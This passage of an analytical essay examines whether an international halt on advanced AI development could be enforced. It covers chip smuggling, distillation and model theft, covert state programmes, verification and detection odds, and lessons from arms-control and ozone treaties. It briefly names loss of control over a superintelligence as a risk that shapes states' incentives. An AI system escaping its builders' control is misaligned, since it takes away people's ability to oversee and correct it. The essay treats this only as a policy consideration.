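China never agreed to the American controls. If it joined a halt, smuggling would break its own promise, and its police would have a reason to look for chips that vendors there now sell openly. If it stayed out but Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan joined, those governments would have a duty to stop the trade. Smuggling should be harder in both cases, but a developer that expected to have no competitors might pay far more for chips than anyone pays today.

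The controls also have large legal exceptions. US officials have approved the sale of about 880,000 less advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, to Chinese buyers, according to The Korea Times. The H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100, so if all these chips arrived, they would add more compute than Epoch AI's median estimate for two years of smuggling. As of late April, however, China had bought none of the newly permitted chips, according to *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a congressional commission that cites the US commerce secretary. Beijing was apparently willing to accept shortages to help its own chipmakers. How many chips reach a state outside the agreement therefore depends on what its government wants to import as well as on what the parties try to stop.

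The smuggling figures also don't measure how well the controls worked. That requires comparing the chips that got through with those the controls stopped. Economists make a similar comparison for carbon emissions. When some countries tax or cap carbon, emissions elsewhere can rise. The leakage rate is that rise divided by the cut in the countries that acted. In a 2014 review of 25 studies, mostly economic models, Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion found typical estimates of 5 to 25 per cent, with an average of 14.

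An equivalent rate for chips would be the number smuggled divided by the number that China would have bought legally without the controls. The 660,000 H100e smuggled would be a leakage rate of 33 per cent if the controls blocked 2 million H100e of purchases, or 13 per cent if they blocked 5 million. Both figures for blocked purchases are hypothetical, but in either case the controls would have left China with much less compute than it wanted.

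A climate policy with 14 per cent leakage keeps 86 per cent of its benefit, but the same rate would be less reassuring for AI, where a single hold-out can undo everyone else's restraint. If the parties held 17 million H100e, roughly what the world outside China has now, and 14 per cent leaked to one hold-out, it would gain about 2.4 million H100e, enough for 80 of the 30,000-chip runs at once.

### Would chips get cheaper for outsiders?

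A carbon tax in some countries raises emissions in others in two main ways. Factories in the countries with the tax lose business to factories elsewhere, or move there. Those countries also buy less coal, oil and gas, which lowers world prices and leads other countries to burn more.

The competition channel applies fairly directly to AI. MIRI expects that companies in party states would have to pay for compliance, so companies in non-party states would undercut them. The companies losing business would then lobby their governments not to join, so this leakage could leave fewer states in the agreement as well as move work outside it.

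A halt could also lower prices for buyers outside the agreement, but this is less certain. American technology companies currently outbid almost everyone for the inputs to AI chips. The House Select Committee reports that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were pressing Micron for as much memory as it could supply, whatever the price, and that advanced chip packaging plants were also short of capacity. If a halt made these companies stop buying, suppliers would have a great deal to sell to other buyers.

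A treaty that only told parties to stop large training runs would leave the chipmakers free to sell to anyone else. Prices would fall and non-parties could buy more, much as they do with oil. The oil comparison breaks down if the treaty also controls chip production and exports. Many countries produce oil, and some would surely stay outside any climate agreement, but the few countries in the chip supply chain could all join and refuse to supply outsiders at any price. The high prices of smuggled chips suggest that even leaky controls make chips dearer for the country they target. (They also pay the smugglers.)

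Controls on chip production have had mixed results. Since 2019 the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced lithography machines out of China, and the committee says China still can't make 5-nanometre chips in large numbers. But Chinese factories bought many older ASML machines, and some have upgraded them with second-hand parts to keep making less advanced 7-nanometre chips. TSMC also made nearly 3 million components for Huawei's AI processors, apparently without knowing it, because a Chinese design company called Sophgo had ordered them as if they were its own.

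Chips that parties already own could also reach states outside the agreement. Most proposals would let people keep using existing AI systems, so some chips would stay in use, but some owners would have loans to repay and hardware they could no longer use as planned. If 1 per cent of a stock of 17 million H100e went missing, a buyer would have 170,000 H100e, enough for five of the 30,000-chip runs at once. To prevent this, MIRI would require parties to gather their chips in monitored clusters.

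### Researchers and offshore work

A halt would make some researchers' work illegal at home, and a state outside the agreement could pay them well to continue it. MIRI argues that few people can advance the most capable systems, so even a handful moving to such a state could make a large difference there. It also expects parties to the agreement to worry about losing talented people, whatever those people go on to work on.

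Governments already compete for AI researchers. Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, says that China has used coercion as well as recruitment programmes such as Thousand Talents to bring them in, and that some American policies have helped China by driving foreigners away. But he thinks the United States has generally been good at keeping the people it attracts. Some people also pass on knowledge without leaving their jobs. In January 2026 an American court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing more than 1,000 files about the company's AI supercomputers while secretly serving as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up.

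Neither Lohn nor MIRI estimates how many researchers would move under a halt. Current migration is a poor guide because researchers now choose between countries where they can do roughly the same work. Under a halt, those who wanted to continue would have to leave, perhaps for a state their own government treated as hostile, and might face arrest if they came home. Those most worried about AI would be the least likely to go, so migration would add to the sorting that Karnofsky described.

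Researchers also need chips. A hundred of the best researchers would do little frontier training in a country with a few thousand old processors, although they might find methods that need less compute. They would add most to a hold-out state that already had plenty of compute.

Research can move to another state without any researchers emigrating. MIRI warns that a party could secretly send research to a non-party where inspectors have no right to go. The host might get money, equipment or a share of the results, and the party could deny any involvement. The Malaysian data centres show that much of this is already practical, since Chinese companies can train models there with few of their own staff on site. That work was commercial and not especially secret, so it is weak evidence of how often governments would try this or how long they could hide it. MIRI's larger concern is that even a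 suspicion of offshore work would damage trust between the parties. Unlike secretly diverting chips at home, this kind of covert programme needs a willing foreign government.

### Methods and copied models

Published methods are the easiest input to move. Once a paper describing a better training technique is public, any laboratory can read it, and it can't be withdrawn. The same is true of models that companies have released for anyone to download. Lohn says Chinese companies have overtaken American ones in this area. MIRI would forbid parties and their citizens from publishing banned research or teaching it abroad, but that would only affect new work.

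Written methods are often not enough to reproduce a technology. Lohn points out that someone with stolen plans for an advanced lithography machine would still struggle to build one and keep it running, because much of the necessary knowledge is in the heads of experienced engineers. He expects this barrier to weaken as companies record more of what their staff know so that AI systems can use it.

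It is hard to say how much published work has helped followers. Chinese models have tended to be about half a year behind the leading American models, according to Lohn, but that gap depends on China's own research, chips and copying as well as anything it learned from papers. A halt would remove some of this help, because a follower can save time by seeing which ideas worked for the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has to find the next ideas itself. This would partly offset whatever the hold-out gained from researchers and chips leaving the parties to the agreement.

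A developer can copy a strong model through *distillation*, by asking it many questions and training its own model on the replies. According to the House Select Committee, Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this through 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which helps explain why such copying is hard to spot among ordinary customers. The committee also found companies that resell access to American models, one of which claims more than 20,000 customers.

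Most of these figures come from the American companies, which have a commercial interest in the dispute, or from resellers advertising their services. They count attempts to copy and don't show how much better the copies became. American law may not forbid distillation, though Lohn lists three statutes that might apply. Under a halt, a state outside the agreement could use distillation to approach the level at which the parties had stopped, if the parties still offered their models to the public. To go further, it would have to do its own research and training.

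A small state that could never get enough chips to train a trillion-parameter model might still run a stolen one. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Training it takes 30,000 H100s for three months, but just holding it in memory takes 25.

The risk of model theft could grow under a halt. Lohn argues that China had little reason to steal American models until recently, but that this is changing as the models become useful for cyberattacks. When a company withholds its best model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos, a foreign government has to steal the model to find out what it can do. A halt would probably leave several such unreleased models in states that joined the agreement. If one of them was already close to the dangerous capability threshold, a state outside the agreement could reach the threshold by stealing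 that model and doing a modest amount of further training.

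## Hidden programmes inside states that signed

A state that signs a halt may already have the chips, researchers and advanced models that an outsider would have to buy or steal. If it keeps developing AI in secret, it also avoids the penalty for refusing to join, at least until it is caught.

In the earlier example of three states, State B joined because stopping would leave it 20 points worse off overall, while refusing would bring a 25-point penalty. But B could also sign and keep building, and suffer a penalty only if the others caught it. If that penalty is also 25 points, B does better to stop only if the chance of getting caught is above 80 per cent. C, which refused to join, would do better to sign and cheat than to stay out, as long as it had any chance of escaping detection. Penalising non-parties can therefore lead states to sign and build secretly instead of openly refusing to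 join, which makes the agreement seem to have more support than it does.

### Greed and fear

The standard model of this problem is the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated than if both did. Suppose two states have agreed to stop building advanced AI. If one stops, the other can win a monopoly by building in secret, which is a larger prize than in an open race because nobody else is competing for it. If one is already cheating, the other will lose by stopping. Since each state does better by building in either case, both build.

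Players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma by punishing cheats in later rounds, as in the tariff model of Downs and colleagues. This does not work if a cheat wins so decisively that there is no later round.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states instead face a *trust dilemma*, in which each wants to hold back if the other does and wants to build only if it expects the other to build. They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race: superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage, and governments are well informed and care above all about survival. They argue that on these assumptions a race is so dangerous, even for the winner, that each government would prefer that nobody built the system.

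The table shows what one state gets in each game. The prisoner's dilemma figures are invented, and the trust dilemma figures are Katzke and Futerman's illustration.

| What the two states do | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| It builds while the other holds back | 5 | 2 |
| Both build | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back while the other builds | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the only stable outcome is that both states build. In the trust dilemma, mutual restraint is also stable, because neither state can gain by breaking it first. With Katzke and Futerman's figures, a state should hold back unless it thinks the other is more than 89 per cent likely to be cheating. If winning alone were worth 9 points instead of 2, that threshold would fall to 50 per cent. Above 10 points, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

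The disagreement is therefore about how much a government expects to gain by winning alone. Katzke and Futerman give three reasons why the gain might be small. A rival might attack before the project was finished, the builders might lose control of the system, or whoever controlled it might take over the builders' own country. Secrecy weakens the first reason, since nobody can attack a project they don't know about, but the two doubt that a project this large could stay secret. The third may not deter a ruler who expects to be the one in control. The remaining reason is loss of control, and governments disagree about how likely that is.

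Two governments could easily see the game differently. If one fears superintelligence and the other mainly wants to win, the first should expect the second to cheat, and its best response is to build as well. Both will hold back only if each sees the game as a trust dilemma and believes the other does too.

Suspicion of a rival can be enough to start a covert programme. Katzke and Futerman imagine American leaders who are 90 per cent sure that they could control a superintelligence. These leaders think there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they don't, and they consider falling under China's power as bad as losing control. Building has a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcome and holding back has a 20 per cent chance, so they build, although they would have preferred that nobody did. If inspections convinced them that the chance of a Chinese project was only 5 per cent,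 they would hold back.

Verification therefore matters in both games. In a prisoner's dilemma it has to catch cheats so that the other parties can punish them, while in a trust dilemma it mostly has to reassure honest governments, which may be easier.

### How much could a party hide?

The most detailed public estimate of a covert programme's size comes from the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario released in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and delay its creation until 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) stress in *AI 2040* that the scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. Dozens of companies keep developing AI under the deal, but slowly and with all of their research public.

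The project estimated how much compute China could secretly divert without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. It assumed that China began a competent effort a year before the deal and that the United States carried out the plan's policies competently. The 80 per cent interval is 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute at the start of the deal. The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, ten times the present total, so the interval is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e.

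In the branch of the scenario with a covert programme, the authors assume that the programme has about 500,000 H100e. That is 0.25 per cent of the world's compute, and enough for 16 of the 30,000-chip training runs at once. Readers have also discussed a median of 1.5 million H100e, but one author pointed out that this figure does not yet allow for detection. The authors expect the covert programme to progress slowly compared with legitimate developers, who use about 100 million H100e for research in the scenario. Under a halt, a covert programme would not have these competitors.

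The estimate depends on good enforcement, which a weak agreement would lack. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers got 3 per cent of world compute into China, more than twice the 1.4 per cent at the top of the *Plan A* interval. The comparison is rough, because the smuggling went on for years, many buyers took the chips, and American officials knew about it, even if they didn't know how much there was. Still, it suggests that hidden compute could exceed 1.4 per cent under a regime with few inspectors and uncooperative transit countries.

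A member of MIRI's technical governance team guesses, more loosely, that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring under the team's own proposed halt, though he concedes that nobody knows. That is 0.05 to 2.5 per cent of today's world total. He expects the number to fall as chips wear out and inspectors find more of them, but says he knows of no good estimate of how long chips last.

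The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its own figures are uncertain. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, wrote that team members had different intuitions about covert programmes while working on the scenario, that substantial uncertainty remained, and that he thought further work could improve the analysis considerably. The team worries much more about covert programmes if a deal comes late, after AI systems have begun to do much of the research.

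### What inspectors would look for

Most plans for verification begin by counting chips. In Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), each party declares its chips, inspectors visit the data centres to count them, and cameras then show whether any leave. Monitoring of new chips can begin at the factory, which Scher and Thiergart think is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a hidden building may be hard to find. Chips that already exist when the agreement begins are the weak point, because inspectors have no complete record of them to check a party's declaration against. A state that expects an agreement can also start diverting chips before anyone has a right to inspect them, which is why the *Plan A* estimate allows for a year's head start.

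Inspectors also need to know what the declared chips are doing. A data centre can keep a register of its work, and inspectors can rerun a sample of it in a facility that both sides trust. The data centre then has to show that it doesn't have enough unexplained chip-hours for a forbidden training run. A centre with 100,000 H100s has about 216 million chip-hours in three months, and the trillion-parameter run needs about 65 million. The centre would have to account for more than 70 per cent of its chip-hours to rule out a single run, and inspectors would have to add up the unexplained hours across all of a party's centres.

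A simpler method limits the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. A group could still answer users' questions, because text is little data, but groups could not exchange the large updates that a big training run needs to be efficient. They think this would require physical access and only minor changes to existing technology. The parties could more simply switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they have no power, but then nobody could use them.

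Site inspections only reach places inspectors know about. To find other sites, governments rely on their own intelligence agencies, which can study satellite images, electricity use and company purchases without the other side's permission. The American think tank IFP recommends that US agencies develop ways to monitor foreign AI compute unilaterally.

People who know about a hidden programme may also reveal it. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, because they have strong precedents and can be used to check almost any claim, from how a company trained its model to how many chips a factory made. A larger programme has more people who might talk. If each of 500 staff independently had a one in a thousand chance of informing a foreign government in a given year, there would be a 39 per cent chance that at least one did. The chance per person might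 be far lower in a police state.

A ban on research is harder to verify than a ban on large training runs. MIRI has no settled definition of the research it would ban, and early evidence suggests that researchers developed about two thirds of recent algorithmic innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s. Counting chips wouldn't reveal that work. MIRI suggests monitoring the researchers instead, for instance by placing auditors in companies that used to develop AI. The leading companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and many believe that only a few hundred are critical to progress. Tracking a few hundred well-known researchers is manageable, though it would become less useful once AI systems could do the research.

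Scher and Thiergart say the vast majority of these methods need years of development, especially those that would prove what a chip had been doing without revealing anything else. They think physical access can often make up for missing technology, so governments could verify many agreements soon if they were willing to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

### The odds of staying hidden

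Several weak detection methods can together have a much better chance of exposing a covert programme than any one of them alone. Suppose chip accounting, site inspections and foreign intelligence each have a 10 per cent chance per year of exposing a programme, and whistleblowers have a 5 per cent chance. If the methods are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is about 31 per cent.

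Several pieces of weak evidence can also add up. Suppose an intelligence agency thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a party has a covert programme. It notices unexplained electricity use, a gap in the chip records and a group of researchers who have stopped publishing. If each observation is three times as likely with a programme as without one, and the observations are independent, the probability rises to 59 per cent. That may be enough to demand an inspection, but the evidence is far from the unambiguous kind that the AI Futures Project has in mind, and other governments might not act on it.

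In practice, signals aren't fully independent. A state with strict internal security may defeat several detection methods at once, which makes the true odds of detection lower than these calculations suggest. But inspectors can also use a clue from one source to decide where to look next.

If a programme has the same probability *d* of detection each year, its chance of staying hidden for *T* years is (1 − *d*)^*T*, because it has to avoid detection every year.

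| Yearly chance of detection | Hidden after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 66% | 35% |
| 30% | 70% | 49% | 24% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.1% |

The length of a hidden programme matters as much as the quality of detection. If inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of finding it each year, a programme that needs two years has about an even chance of finishing undetected. If a shortage of chips stretches it to four years, that chance falls to 24 per cent. To get the same result for a two-year programme through better detection alone, inspectors would need a 51 per cent chance of finding it each year. Limiting chips therefore helps verification even when it can't stop a programme.

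If several parties cheat, it is more likely that at least one programme stays hidden. With three covert programmes and a 30 per cent yearly chance of catching each, there is a 56 per cent chance that at least one is still hidden after four years. If the yearly chance of catching each is only 10 per cent, the chance that at least one is still hidden rises to 96 per cent.

The formula assumes that the chance of detection is the same every year, which is unlikely. A programme may be most exposed at the beginning, while it is gathering chips, and harder to find once it has settled down. It may also become easier to find over time, as staff leave and detection technology improves. *Plan A* judges that inspectors would very likely catch a programme as large as the one in its scenario, though it expresses less confidence in this than in its other reason for confidence. By 2040, it expects lie detectors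 and AI systems that can inspect a site without leaking its secrets to rule out covert programmes almost completely. Governments could not rely on either technology for this today.

Nobody knows what *d*, the yearly chance of detecting a hidden programme, would be for an AI agreement. The Soviet Union and Iraq both hid large weapons programmes for years after signing treaties that banned them, so 10 per cent is not absurdly pessimistic.

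Detection also has to come in time. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that if a regime finds a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, the other parties learn of the run without having had any warning. Even a fairly high yearly chance of detection can therefore be of little use if most discoveries come late.

### Inspectors and spies

States could improve the odds of detecting hidden programmes by giving inspectors more access, but this can also put the inspected state's security at risk. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this trade-off to explain why arms control is so rare. As Daley summarises their account, the access a state needs to judge whether its adversary is complying can also reveal weaknesses that the adversary's opponents could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement needs enough inspection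 to reveal cheating without revealing too much else, and often no level of inspection meets both conditions.

Suppose two governments each want at least a 30 per cent yearly chance of catching a hidden programme in the other's country, but the most access either will allow gives only a 10 per cent chance. They can give up on an agreement, sign one and accept the lower chance, or limit the agreement to what they can check from outside.

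In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered the United States three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit suspicious sites, where they could also spy. The two sides had other disagreements, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

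How serious this problem would be for an AI agreement depends on the technology. Daley cites work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that compares missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, stay in one place and are easy to recognise, so other countries can count them from a distance. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of commercial secrets.

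Katzke and Futerman put a superintelligence project near the missile end, saying it would look very different from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy. Daley thinks AI compute is somewhere in between, because a large data centre is easy to see but may be running permitted research, commercial work, intelligence analysis and military work on the same chips. His view fits present practice better, since companies train their most advanced models on the same kind of hardware they use to serve customers. A foreign inspector checking how such a centre used its chips could also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its compute in a crisis and which sites worked for the military.

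Better monitoring technology won't necessarily solve this. A system that can recognise a forbidden training run from a few harmless-looking measurements can probably be used to learn other things from them too. The inspected state also has to worry about what a future AI system might work out from data the inspectors have stored. Daley describes a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, the remaining uncertainty gives opponents of the agreement at home a reason to demand stricter checks, and those checks would make the fear of spying worse.

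Daley proposes designing the checks so that the inspected state can confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have shown ways to reduce leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he says it is still conjecture whether anyone could do so for frontier compute against a hostile government. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, is more hopeful that starting research and policy changes now could reduce both the cost of verification and the security concerns. Harack still expects severe political obstacles to detailed checks on mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons.

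MIRI answers that governments frightened enough to sign a halt would accept fairly invasive inspection, because espionage is a minor problem compared with extinction. This is plausible for a government that shares MIRI's fears, but such a government is probably in a trust dilemma already and has little wish to cheat. A government that signed to escape a penalty, like state C, has more reason to cheat and less reason to let inspectors in. If the others badly want its signature, they may have to settle for the inspections it will allow, so the state that most needs inspecting could end up limiting inspection for every signatory.

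## What happened under earlier agreements with weak enforcement

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 avoided the dispute over inspectors by not providing for any. Its parties promised not to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. A party that suspected another of cheating could ask for an explanation or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of five security agreements for lessons about AI, attributes the Convention's failure to its lack of verification and its reliance on states' own reports.

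The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its programme, much of it through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. This is an unusually clear selection effect, because the only one of the two leading developers still working on the weapons was the one willing to break the agreement in secret.

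Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992 and said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The Biological Weapons Convention gave the United States no way to prove that it was complying. In a trust dilemma, such suspicion can start a covert programme, although Soviet leaders might have wanted the weapons anyway.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

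In April 1979 an accident nearly exposed the programme. Workers at Compound 19, a military facility in Sverdlovsk, removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, and nobody replaced it. The machinery ran for several hours without it, and anthrax spores drifted over a ceramics factory and the surrounding area. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* reports that the military was preparing the anthrax for use in missiles. It lists Sverdlovsk as the only well-documented accident in an illegal state weapons programme since the Convention took effect in 1975.

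Soviet reports listed 96 anthrax cases and 66 deaths, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting* reports 77 confirmed cases of inhalational anthrax and 68 deaths, from a release that may have contained only a few milligrams of spores. Witnesses put the deaths at about 105, and one article claimed as many as a thousand. The KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, so the true figure will probably never be known.

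Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for the outbreak, which killed dozens of people near a weapons laboratory. The United States asked Moscow about it within a year, but the meat story was hard to disprove from abroad, and some Western scientists found it plausible. The violation remained unproven for 13 years, until Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Two years later, scientists published a map showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

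The wider programme came to light because Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989, 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments later tried to add inspections to the Convention, which still has no inspectors, but Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected the proposal because of concerns about companies' proprietary information.

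### Nuclear hold-outs and hidden sites

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and bars all its other members from having them. Four other states have nuclear weapons today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined in 1985, left in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can't have pushed all four nuclear-armed states outside it into building weapons, because Israel had probably built its first by 1967, a year before the treaty opened for signature. The four also had help from abroad. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, a party to the treaty. His network later helped Libya, Iran and North Korea, all members of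 the treaty at the time, to cheat on it by selling them designs and equipment.

No country has produced a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS. That is true as far as anyone knows, but North Korea separated some of its plutonium while it was still a member, and Iraq came close to producing a weapon.

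Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have to declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that none of it goes missing. In Iraq, inspectors checked the declared sites, but after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium elsewhere. The effort continued for about nine years, until Iraq lost the Gulf War and inspectors gained much wider access.

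CSIS reports that Iraq had a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA considers 25 kilograms enough for a bomb. Experts have since concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from its first test. Foreign suppliers had provided the uranium as fuel for research reactors, and inspectors had counted it regularly, but they missed Iraq's plan to turn it into a weapon and the enrichment work at other sites.

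Until then, the IAEA had mostly checked that declarations were *correct*, meaning that declared material was where the state said it was. After Iraq, it also set out to check that they were *complete*, meaning that the state had nothing else to declare. The Additional Protocol, which the agency approved in 1997, made this more practical. States that accept it must declare more, including some non-nuclear buildings, and inspectors can visit suspicious places much more easily. By 2021, 133 countries had concluded an Additional Protocol.

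Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure of inspections in countries with an Additional Protocol. The older inspection system repeatedly missed undeclared sites, although every programme it missed was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. This record is encouraging, but it includes only a few known attempts at serious cheating under the strongest nuclear inspection systems, and it would not include undetected violations.

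The Protocol is also voluntary, so states that want to hide nuclear work can stay out of it, as they can with the treaty itself. Syria never brought one into force, and the IAEA largely missed the reactor at Al-Kibar that Israel bombed in 2007. Iran had not signed one when an exile opposition group revealed its secret sites in 2002. Inspectors did useful work in Iran after that, but they needed the group's tip to know where to look.

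Iran's later history suggests that a state that has cheated may still comply with a later agreement. In 2015 it accepted tight limits on its nuclear program and extensive inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran kept complying for a while, as the IAEA confirmed, then reduced its compliance as the sanctions grew harsher. Miller advises giving states prompt relief when they strike a bargain, and presumably that relief also has to last.

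### Training in a country that never signed

The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed in 1919 under threat of renewed war, barred it from having tanks, military aircraft or poison gas. Allied inspectors worked inside Germany to check compliance. The Soviet Union was not a party to the treaty, and the inspectors had no right to go there.

By 1921 German officers were in secret talks with Moscow. German pilots began training at Lipetsk, south of Moscow, in 1925, and later in the decade the two armies opened a tank school near Kazan and a site for testing poison gas. In return, the Soviet Union got access to German technology and training. MIRI fears this kind of offshore arrangement under an AI agreement.

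The *Manchester Guardian* revealed parts of the arrangement in December 1926, about five years after the secret talks began. A former German chancellor, Philipp Scheidemann, then attacked it in parliament, and the government fell. But the exposure changed very little, because nobody who could have punished Germany wanted to. The training continued, and the Allied inspectors went home a few weeks later because the former enemies were trying to improve relations. Hitler ended the cooperation in 1933 for his own reasons.

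The schools were small. Lipetsk trained a few hundred airmen at most, and large-scale rearmament came only after 1933, in the open from 1935. For more than a decade, the treaty kept the German armed forces much weaker than they would otherwise have been. But the schools preserved a core of trained people and tested designs, which made the later expansion faster. A covert AI programme could be dangerous in the same way without reaching the dangerous capability threshold. By keeping a few dozen good researchers working, it would give its owner a head start if the agreement collapsed.

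### A gas that anyone could measure

The violators in the CFC-11 case were companies. CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam, and it destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade with states outside it, and its members agreed to end CFC production by 2010. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam leaks the gas for decades, so emissions should have declined gradually.

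In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year from 2015 to 2017. Changes in how the air circulates and breaks the gas down could have slowed the decline, so the researchers looked for other signs of new emissions. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by half, which pointed to new emissions in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, high readings of CFC-11 had also begun to coincide with high readings of industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia.

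Emissions estimated with a simple model of the atmosphere rose from 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002 to 2012 to 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014 to 2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, or about 25 per cent. More detailed simulations also showed an increase, but possibly only half as large. Montzka and colleagues thought old foam and accidental by-products were unlikely explanations, which left unreported new production as the likely one.

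Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) narrowed down the source in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. Eastern mainland China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, plus or minus 3,000 tonnes. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Nobody has located the rest, because other parts of the world have too few stations.

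In 2018 investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, visited some of the buyers and obtained evidence that 18 companies in 10 Chinese provinces were using CFC-11 to make foam. Traders told the group that most of China's foam industry used it because it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives. China had failed to make its factories keep the promise it had made, but none of this suggests that the government had decided to cheat.

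The Chinese government began inspections in late 2018 and announced tougher enforcement. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, or 26 per cent, between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their level before the rise. The inspectors found far less illegal production than the air measurements implied, so many producers may have shut down before anyone reached them.

The violation took about five years to detect and less than two to reverse. The reversal was quick partly because the Chinese government had little to gain from cheap foam. The damage will outlast the violation, though. Most CFC-11 stays in the foam at first, so the measured emissions imply hidden production of perhaps 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year, much of which has yet to leak out.

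### The states that stopped

Cases like these become famous because somebody cheated, so they are a poor guide to how often treaties work. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four states had them when he spoke and nine have them now, although dozens have the money and expertise to build them, according to CSIS.

Ten other states did some work towards a nuclear weapon and then stopped: Sweden, Switzerland, Yugoslavia, South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina, Brazil, South Africa, Iraq and Libya. Nine states have the bomb today. Lists that include governments which only looked into the idea name about twenty. The count depends on what qualifies as a weapons programme, and Argentina's intentions, for instance, are still disputed.

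The treaty deserves only part of the credit. A war ended Iraq's programme, and American pressure did most to end those in South Korea and Taiwan. South Africa dismantled six finished bombs before it joined in 1991, and Argentina and Brazil gave up their efforts before joining later in the decade. Many of the states in von Stein's study of the IMF also changed course before signing. The treaty still helped the three countries. For example, inspectors could check South Africa's account of what it had done and reassure its neighbours.

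The effect on governments that never started a weapons programme is much harder to see. A secret programme may leave behind a building, a purchase record or a scientist who can describe it, but a government that considered building a bomb and decided that inspectors would probably catch it leaves almost no evidence. Leaving out these governments makes the agreements look less effective than they were, while leaving out undiscovered cheats has the opposite effect.

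The percentage of members that cheated is not much help either, because it depends on which members are counted. CSIS names five members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that secretly worked on nuclear weapons: Libya, Iran, Syria, North Korea and Iraq. That is under 3 per cent of more than 190 members, but most members could never have built a bomb or did not want one. If about 40 had been serious candidates, the share would be one in eight. Neither figure shows how many members would have tried to build a bomb without the treaty.

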